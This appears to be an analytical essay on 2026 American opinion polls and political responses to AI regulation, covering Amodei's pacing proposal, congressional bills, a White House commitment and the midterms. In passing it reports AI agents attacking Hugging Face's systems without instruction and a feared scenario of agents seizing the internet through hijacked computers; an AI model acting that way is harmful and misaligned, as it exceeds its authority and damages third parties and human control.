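In *New Polling* (2026), the AI Policy Institute describes its work as educating people about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI", and it has a sister organisation that campaigns for AI legislation. The release reported that 81% of likely voters preferred guardrails to no regulation, both in ten competitive House districts and in eight states with Senate races.

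The institute's numbers do not look inflated next to those of pollsters with no stake in the outcome. In June, 56% of its respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, close to Pew's 52%. Fox found more support than the institute did for putting safety ahead of innovation. The institute's interests show more clearly in how it presents the results. It headed a chart of Republican opinion with the claim that "every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but in its topline results, 61% of Republicans preferred government-led standards and 49% supported shared international ones. It also reported that the widest gap between the parties was 11 points, on export controls, but the gap was 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation.

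Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict rules, selected and summarised other organisations' polls in a memo. The memo is useful for finding polls but a poor guide to their results. It concludes that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but most of the polls it lists asked about rules for AI, which people can want without opposing the technology. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, only 21% chose even a temporary ban on more powerful systems over guardrails.

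There is less evidence from industry-funded polls. Public Citizen's list includes a February 2026 poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund. In that poll, about 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. A sponsor trying to play down public concern would be unlikely to publicize that result, but the question was about weapons, not rules for AI companies. The most striking result from the industry's side is still Rosenblatt's one-sided 2024 poll on SB 1047.

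The university, Pew and Fox polls are the best guide to opinion on regulation. Like the advocates' polls, they show that a majority, including a majority of Republicans, wants more government action. They do not support claims of near-unanimity, which mostly come from questions that left out drawbacks or moderate alternatives.

### How much AI mattered to voters

AI looks important when people rate issues one at a time. In March, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, the same share as for Iran getting a nuclear bomb. But more voters were that concerned about inflation (86%), healthcare (81%), petrol prices (80%), unemployment (73%) and gun violence (69%).

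Few voters chose AI when they had to pick their top issues. In the poll Jain described, from late May and early June, only 6% put it among their top two. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name in their own words the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Economic issues led by a wide margin, and many people specifically mentioned prices.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, based on polling by David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research. This and Jain's result could both be true. If most voters choose the cost of living, healthcare or the economy, the other issues split the remaining voters, and AI could outrank several well-known ones with only a small share.

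Verasight's July headline, that Americans want policymakers to focus on AI, relies on how few people ticked "do nothing" in a list that contained only AI policies. This is not evidence that AI is an important issue to voters, because someone could tick the dividend without giving AI any further thought.

Congressional staff saw voters' priorities similarly. In April, 6% of senior staff (7% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). These beliefs gave members of Congress little electoral reason to act quickly on AI.

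That could change. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. Growing opposition to data centres suggests one way this might happen. By the summer, 44% of adults strongly opposed having one in their area, up from 31% in the spring. But a voter who cares about electricity bills or water may have no strong view on testing frontier models.

### Preferences in seven countries

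American surveys cannot show whether people in other countries share these preferences. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the same survey in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. At least 2,000 people from online panels took part in each country, 14,239 in all.

The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had three features: its aim (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop the rules (governments or technology firms), and the level at which they would apply (national or international). Respondents compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks in that field. Because the features varied at random,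 if proposals with a particular feature won more often, that feature must have been the reason.

The table shows the preferences from the experiment and the average answer to a separate question about whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Country | AI requires regulation | Aim | Who makes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
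| Britain | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, more weakly | No clear preference | International |

Fox's May poll also found Americans divided between national and international rules, with 51% wanting to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting to act independently.

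Across all seven countries, a proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety. This figure understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Let w be the share of people who chose safety when one proposal offered safety and the other innovation. Then

0.12 = 0.57 × [w − (1 − w)]

which gives w ≈ 0.61. About 61% chose the safety proposal in those pairs and 39% chose innovation. The preference is real but much less lopsided than the 80% to 19% in Fox's poll, which covers only Americans and asked about that trade-off alone. In the experiment, people also had to weigh who would make the rules and where they would apply, and some were not paying attention. In the American sample, 43.5% failed a demanding attention check, though preferences were only slightly stronger among those who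 passed.

The other two preferences were about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, only about 53% chose government over company rules when the two proposals differed on that point, and in the workplace questions there was no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American emphasis on innovation and company-led rules is out of step with public opinion, including in the United States. Their evidence is strong on innovation but weaker on who should write the rules. Because every proposal was a form of regulation, the experiment could not measure how many people would have preferred no regulation.

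People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a stronger preference for safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. Trust in technology firms was not clearly related to support for regulation either, unlike in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. Warnings might therefore increase demand for safety rules if they lead people to see AI as riskier. But the survey recorded each person's views only once, and people who already favoured caution may have been more inclined to call AI a risk.

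## January to September 2026: the company heads' warnings and Washington's answer

While pollsters were recording these preferences, Amodei was calling for increasingly strong measures. At the start of 2026 he mainly wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices. In June he proposed giving the federal government the power to block dangerous models, and in September he called on the whole industry to slow down.

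### From disclosure to a power to block

In January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of very capable AI, including loss of control, biological weapons, tyranny and mass unemployment. By March, journalists were complaining that company heads were frightening the public, and in April OpenAI called for calmer language about AI.

Other technology leaders were lobbying against new rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was close to signing an executive order on AI in May when technology billionaires persuaded him to back off. The same week, more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to test and approve powerful models before their release. The administration evidently issued an order soon afterwards, because Amodei thanked it in June for one that moved "incrementally towards a greater role for government".

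In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, and wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's for certifying aircraft. Models above a computing-power threshold would have to pass tests by a qualified outside body for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

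This was a big change from Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024. Amodei said nobody had known then what form the dangers would take, but he thought Claude Mythos had removed that uncertainty, at least for cyberattacks. He said even stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that it was too early to write them.

When Musk warned the governors about AI in 2017, he offered no proposal. Amodei published his essay with draft legislation on testing and a plan for dealing with job losses, and promised substantial money to support them. The testing rules would have applied to Anthropic's own best models, so he was asking for rules that could cost his company a great deal.

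But in 2026 AI companies already faced government control without the law Amodei proposed. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos that forced Anthropic to disable the model for all users for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). On the day the department agreed to relax them, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Amodei's proposal would have limited the power to block models to the four named dangers and included protection against political favouritism. After losing its best product for two weeks, Anthropic might reasonably prefer such a law to unpredictable orders.

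### A summer of manifestos

Axios reported that by mid-July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a detailed statement of their views, all within about five weeks, and that all three wanted frontier AI regulated soon. Zuckerberg, by contrast, told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described the dispute as a choice between spreading powerful AI widely and containing it.

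*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

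They said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

In an invented example, two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races), so both race and each gets 1. If a regulator imposes a fine of 2 for racing, a company that races gets 2 instead of 3 if its rival slows down and −1 instead of 0 if its rival races, so both slow down and each gets 3. A company head can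 therefore sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to race. Musk had made much the same argument to the governors.

Companies stood to gain a lot from racing. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. Still, companies sometimes slowed down voluntarily. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Around the same time, according to Axios, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Weeks later, Amodei was calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

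People also had a reason for alarm that summer besides executives' opinions. AI agents from OpenAI had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to.

### Pressure on Congress before the essay

Much of the political pressure after Amodei's September essay predated it. By 3 September Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. He had also appealed directly to company heads to pause development.

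On 6 September Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

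OpenAI also called that week for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would keep supporting some state laws (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). This went well beyond Altman's Senate testimony of May 2025. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. By 11 September, members of Congress were pleading with Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson not to send members home before the midterm elections while the threat from AI was unresolved.

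Amodei's essay came out on 12 September, too late to have caused any of this. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credited Coxon's resignation with bringing the safety debate to the wider public that week, and described the essay as adding to a surge of outrage that had already begun. This was a reporter's judgement, not a count of articles or speeches, but the order of events supports it. Coxon was an insider warning about his own employers, so he was part of the same wave of warnings as the company heads, though he had far less to gain than they did from attracting investors or shaping the rules.

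### Saturday 12 September

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, set out the day's events hour by hour.

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of about 3,800 words |
| About 11 a.m. | Musk | A quotation from the essay and the words "Dario is right" |
| 12.30 p.m. | Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" |
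| 7 p.m. | Hassabis | A post saying that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work |
| Late evening | David Sacks, a former Trump official | A challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government |

Berkowitz wrote that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace of development. This is a generous reading of some very short posts. Musk did not say what his company, by then called SpaceXAI, would do differently. He also had a business interest in good relations with Anthropic, which was renting a lot of data centre capacity from him. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but promised nothing on Google's behalf.

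Berkowitz also described Musk's support as a shock because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk had stayed out of the recent ones, but he had signed the best-known call, the pause letter of March 2023.

Altman went further, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This was the most expensive step any of the four announced that Saturday, so it is better evidence of real concern than the posts, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

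### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. News reports tended to mention only the six-month figure. Berkowitz's first story, for example, said it could happen "in as little as six months".

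Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said the models had little ability then to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those problems. By 2026 researchers could learn a lot, and he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. The explanation is plausible, but it means he judged a pause pointless when Anthropic was trying to catch up with OpenAI and useful once it was among the leaders.

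His plan had three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who had committed to it by 16 September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic, with OpenAI promising to follow |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | No one |
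| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | No one |

Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine how a company trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank cannot end the arrangement. Anthropic's promise was voluntary, and Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other companies.

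The first step lets outsiders verify whether a company is keeping to a slower pace, but the limits on speed come in the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement between AI companies to improve their models more slowly could closely resemble such a deal.

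For the third step, Amodei described several possible agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

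After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked the American government for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China. The testing law repeated the June proposal, which Congress had had three months to consider.

### Capture, China and who should decide

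Sacks replied that if the companies believed what they were saying, they should slow down at once. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The accusation of capture was old, but Sacks added a way for outsiders to test it, by seeing whether the companies slowed down.

The companies could point to some actions. Anthropic had committed on its own to inspection by evaluators, OpenAI had slowed Astra in August, and Altman said his company did not need a new law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. But Anthropic's promise concerned inspection, not speed, so it did not meet Sacks's test. That test is also too strict. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company may truly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, so its refusal would not prove that it was lying.

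The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a related accusation, writing that Amodei was arguing for an end to open models and for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Amodei's proposed tests would have covered every developer's models, including Anthropic's. They could still be harder on open models in practice, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. A regulator who needed to be able to reverse a release would have good reason to treat the two differently, which would probably benefit Anthropic's business.

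Sacks and others also argued that if American companies slowed down, Chinese rivals without the same worries would catch up. Amodei largely agreed. He wrote that democracies could slow down only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allowed, and that slowing further would create serious risks to national security. He proposed restricting chip sales to keep the lead large, and also seeking an agreement with China.

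That answer leaves a gap in his plan. If American companies were nine months ahead, for instance, they could slow down by at most nine months without China, and Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Unless the lead was at least that long, he would need China's cooperation, which he considered the most difficult part of the plan. Axios had reported in July that Chinese open models were catching up. The China objection is therefore stronger against a long slowdown than a short one, and it is weak against the embedded evaluators, who need not delay anything.

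Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, asked who should decide. The unelected heads of four private companies had spent a Saturday agreeing in public on how fast a technology that affects everyone should advance. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, thought distrust was the main barrier to a pause, because few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who came from inside it.

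Amodei's reply, in the essay, was that society "must have a say" in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. Anthropic was also asking Congress for a law, so it was not claiming the right to decide alone. This is a reasonable defence of the second and third steps, but a weaker one of the first, which the companies had designed themselves. It also assumes that elected leaders wanted to decide, but within two days the most powerful of them had said they did not want new rules.

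### The answer from Trump and Congress

Trump said that weekend that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. On Monday 14 September he rejected calls for new rules, as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported. On social media he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. That last claim had some support, since in June his administration had got one leading model withdrawn and another delayed without any new law.

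Johnson told CNN on Sunday that he wanted a "partnership" with the companies. On Tuesday he said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. He ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its lead over China. Sanders wanted something like a moratorium, but Amodei had said clearly that he did not. Johnson also ignored the companies' main argument, that none of them could slow down much alone.

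Democrats were more eager to act. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that House Democrats met privately to discuss AI and that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election, called for sweeping action. Barack Obama urged prospective presidential candidates to prepare a "very clear plan" for AI.

The parties were beginning to take sides, though not completely. Bannon and Sanders spoke at the same AI conference in Washington on 15 September. The retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis disagreed with Trump that the issue was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress might then put into law. In Zaller's model, Republicans who hear their president call a warning a hoax gain a new reason to resist it. Polls taken later that month offer a test of this.

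In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz, who was helping them, said his Commerce Committee might soon consider AI legislation if the two parties could agree. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She opposed light rules and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Several senators said AI regulation got little discussion at the Republicans' policy lunch on 15 September.

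The companies also disagreed about these talks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Altman and Amodei had agreed on Saturday that AI development needed to slow down, but by Monday their companies were on different sides of the main Senate negotiation. The two companies had split in much the same way over SB 1047.

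Congress did not lack proposals. The table shows the main bills that members were promoting in September.

| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; states lose the power to regulate AI development for three years |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
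| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Powerful models must have a "kill switch"; the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns |
| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz (Democrats), Senate | A safety board sets enforceable standards and gets access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Text not published by mid-September |

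These bills are weak evidence that the September essay influenced lawmakers. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced theirs before it appeared, and the Thune–Klobuchar bill built on one that its sponsors had taken through committee in the previous Congress. None of the bills, as Roll Call describes them, includes embedded evaluators, the essay's most distinctive measure. Amodei's June proposal included safety testing and incident reports, but many other people had suggested them too.

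Two of Kingdon's three streams were in place, since lawmakers in both parties recognised a problem and several proposals were ready or nearly so. The third, political will, was missing because the president, the Speaker and much of the Senate's Republican leadership either opposed new rules or were in no hurry. Warner, a former technology executive, said that Congress never did anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not passed a budget and asked why anyone thought it would manage AI.

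### The White House meeting

Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning the AI companies' leaders to the White House, and the meeting took place on 29 September. Amodei had already dined privately with Trump, which he declined to discuss, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026). The magazine expected Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a backer of the super PAC Leading the Future, to represent the company instead of Altman.

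Before the meeting, Trump said the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026). This made the third step of Amodei's plan unlikely while Trump was in office, regardless of what China would accept.

Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch with a group that included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the document creates no legally binding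 rules.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the text makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Johnson praised the document as the industry's statement of principles but did not commit to legislation. When a reporter asked Trump why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

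The warnings probably helped bring about the meeting. Johnson announced it three days after the essay, at a press conference responding to the industry's fears, and until then the White House had shown no sign of wanting a new safety agreement. Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face incident may have mattered just as much. The promised independent audits resemble Amodei's first step, but audits can be occasional, and he wanted evaluators to work inside the companies all the time. The agreement did not include the testing law or the coordinated limits on speed that he had requested.

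The Biden White House had also obtained voluntary commitments in 2023, but Biden then added binding reporting duties, whereas Trump said he wanted no new rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more positive about self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by Cato, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as in many ways a positive step but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

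On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected. The bill did not yet have a number, and Warner can hardly have expected it to pass, so the request served mainly to make Republicans oppose it in public. The failed request does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

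Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said any federal standard must also deal with the growing number of different state laws. Schatz responded to the case for voluntary commitments by asking whether anyone trusted firms heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

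Hawley broke with his party's leaders that day in the *Washington Post*, where he cited national security in calling for mandatory testing of models before release. He also planned a bill on AI companies' liability. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. Otherwise, he wanted it to take up AI between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

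## After September 2026: opinion, the midterm elections and Congress

Pollsters asked Americans about AI at least eight times between Amodei's essay of 12 September and the midterm elections of 3 November. Only a few of the published results can show whether opinion had changed, because most have no earlier figure from the same question for comparison.

### Polls in the weeks after the essay

The AI Policy Institute ran the quickest poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump had called the issue a hoax. When asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. In June, 69% of the institute's respondents had preferred government safety review to helping companies develop AI quickly. People can value safety in general without wanting the government to review models, so the higher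 figure in September isn't evidence of a rise.

Only 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his work as president, but 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Republicans put safety ahead of innovation by 73% to 18%. When asked which Trump put first, 28% of Republicans said safety and 30% didn't know, so many of his supporters had evidently not heard his attack on the warnings.

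Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives one of the few repeated results. Of 1,074 likely voters surveyed on 16, 17 and 20 September, 64% said the government needed to regulate AI and 26% said it should leave the matter to the free market. In March, 61% had wanted regulation. The September poll had a margin of error of ±3 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin on the change is about ±4.2 points, so the three-point rise could easily be sampling error.

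Reuters and Ipsos asked the question closest to Amodei's proposal. According to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), more than half of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, and nearly three in four said technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm.

Several other polls covered the pace of AI and the government's response. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll, and *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) describes a Harris poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies (CAPS). A Taiwanese report, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026), gives detailed figures from a second Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) presents a survey by the University of Southern California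 (USC).

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | 57% say the Trump administration does not take AI's risks seriously enough; 54% say so of Congress |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris | Reported 2 October | Voters | 74% want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI |
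| USC | October | 2,980 Americans | 76% say the government does too little to regulate AI |

The USC figure is the easiest to misread, because it looks like a rise in opinion after the September warnings. It is eight points higher than the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer result, when 68% thought the government had done too little. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the surveys also differed. The Annenberg centre belongs to the University of Pennsylvania and used a different panel, and USC ran its survey for a podcast series about data centres and trust. Whether the gap comes from these differences or from a change in opinion can't be determined from these two results alone.

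The word "bipartisan" probably raised support for the agency in the Harvard poll, since it removes the worry that the other party would control it. AP-NORC, a neutral pollster, found that 64% said AI was developing too fast. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports another September poll in which only half of registered voters said so, even though a new group launched by Alex Bores to campaign for AI safeguards had commissioned it. Wording or sampling may explain this difference too.

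Fear of losing control of AI has not clearly grown. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% said AI could threaten the future of humanity. The wording and the populations differ, but if three years of warnings had greatly increased this fear, the polls would probably show some sign of it.

Reuters and Ipsos repeated one question, and opposition to the government using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57%, according to 商傳媒. The question is about the government's own use of AI, so the result is weak evidence of demand for rules on AI companies.

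### Testing Navigator's six-point rise

The best-documented change in public opinion comes from Navigator Research, a polling project whose advisers come mainly from progressive groups and trade unions. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) report in *Views of AI and data centers* that 60% of registered voters in December 2025 wanted more regulation of AI "to limit its potential negative impact on society". Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 66% in early October 2026.

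The December survey had 1,000 respondents, plus 382 extra interviews with smaller groups such as Asian American voters and independents. Pollsters use such extra interviews mainly to study those groups, so the calculation below leaves them out. Navigator describes each of its waves as about 1,000 interviews in *Healthcare and MAHA* (2026), which gives the October sample. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is

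SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes. With Navigator's figures,

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34/1,000) ≈ 0.0215

The six-point rise is about 2.8 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, random sampling would produce a difference at least this large in only about one in 200 pairs of polls. The 95% margin of error on the change is ±4.2 points, so the true rise is probably between about 2 and 10 points.

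That calculation treats both polls as simple random samples, but Navigator recruits people from an opt-in online panel. Its reported margin of ±3.1 is what the simple formula gives for 1,000 people, so it does not account for weighting. A design effect of d divides the 2.8 by √d, which brings it below the usual threshold of 1.96 once d exceeds about 2.0. The AI Policy Institute's June poll had a design effect of 1.85, and *AI Principles* had 2.31. The rise is probably real, but heavy weighting would put it in doubt.

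Even if the rise were certain, its cause would not be. Trump signed his order against state AI laws three days after Navigator finished its December survey. On Wlezien's thermostat model, that order alone could have increased demand for regulation. Over the next ten months Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and residents across the country fought data centres. If demand had risen steadily, only about half a point of the six would have come in the three or four weeks after 12 September, but all six could have come in those weeks. Two polls ten months apart cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Isolating the effect of the September warnings would have required asking the same question in early September and again later that month. Even then, the essay's effect would be hard to separate from that of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic four days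 earlier.

Navigator's figures by party offer a test of whether Trump's "hoax" remark turned Republicans against regulation.

| Want more regulation | December 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 63% | 74% | +11 |
| Independents | 52% | 56% | +4 |
| Republicans | 59% | 61% | +2 |

Republican support did not visibly fall. If each poll included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error on the change in their support is roughly ±7 points, so a drop of more than five points is unlikely. Democratic support changed more, and the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 13. Under the same assumption about sample size, that nine-point increase is just within the margin of error. The parties may have begun to divide over AI, as Zaller's theory would predict once their leaders took sides, but most of the division would come from Democrats becoming more supportive of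 regulation.

### A faster rise in salience

Attention to AI grew more clearly than support for regulating it. Navigator asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% picked AI, compared with 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The share rose by an average of about half a point a month until August and five points a month after that. The ten-point rise from August to October has a margin of error of about ±3 points, or ±4.5 if the design effect was as high as 2.

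This is the strongest evidence that opinion changed around the time of the September warnings, and it matches their timing far more closely than a ten-month comparison does. But monthly polls can't separate the essay's effect from the effects of Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face attack, Trump's lunch with technology leaders or campaign advertising about data centres. The share was also already rising between August and September.

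AI also started from a very low base. People could choose five issues, so 21% is not a large share. AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). In the September poll for Bores's organisation, AI came last of 13 issues.

### Data centres, jobs and safety in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In the AP Voter Poll of midterm voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including healthcare, immigration and AI. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters also seemed exhausted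 and exasperated by Trump, which is a simpler explanation for Republican losses than AI policy.

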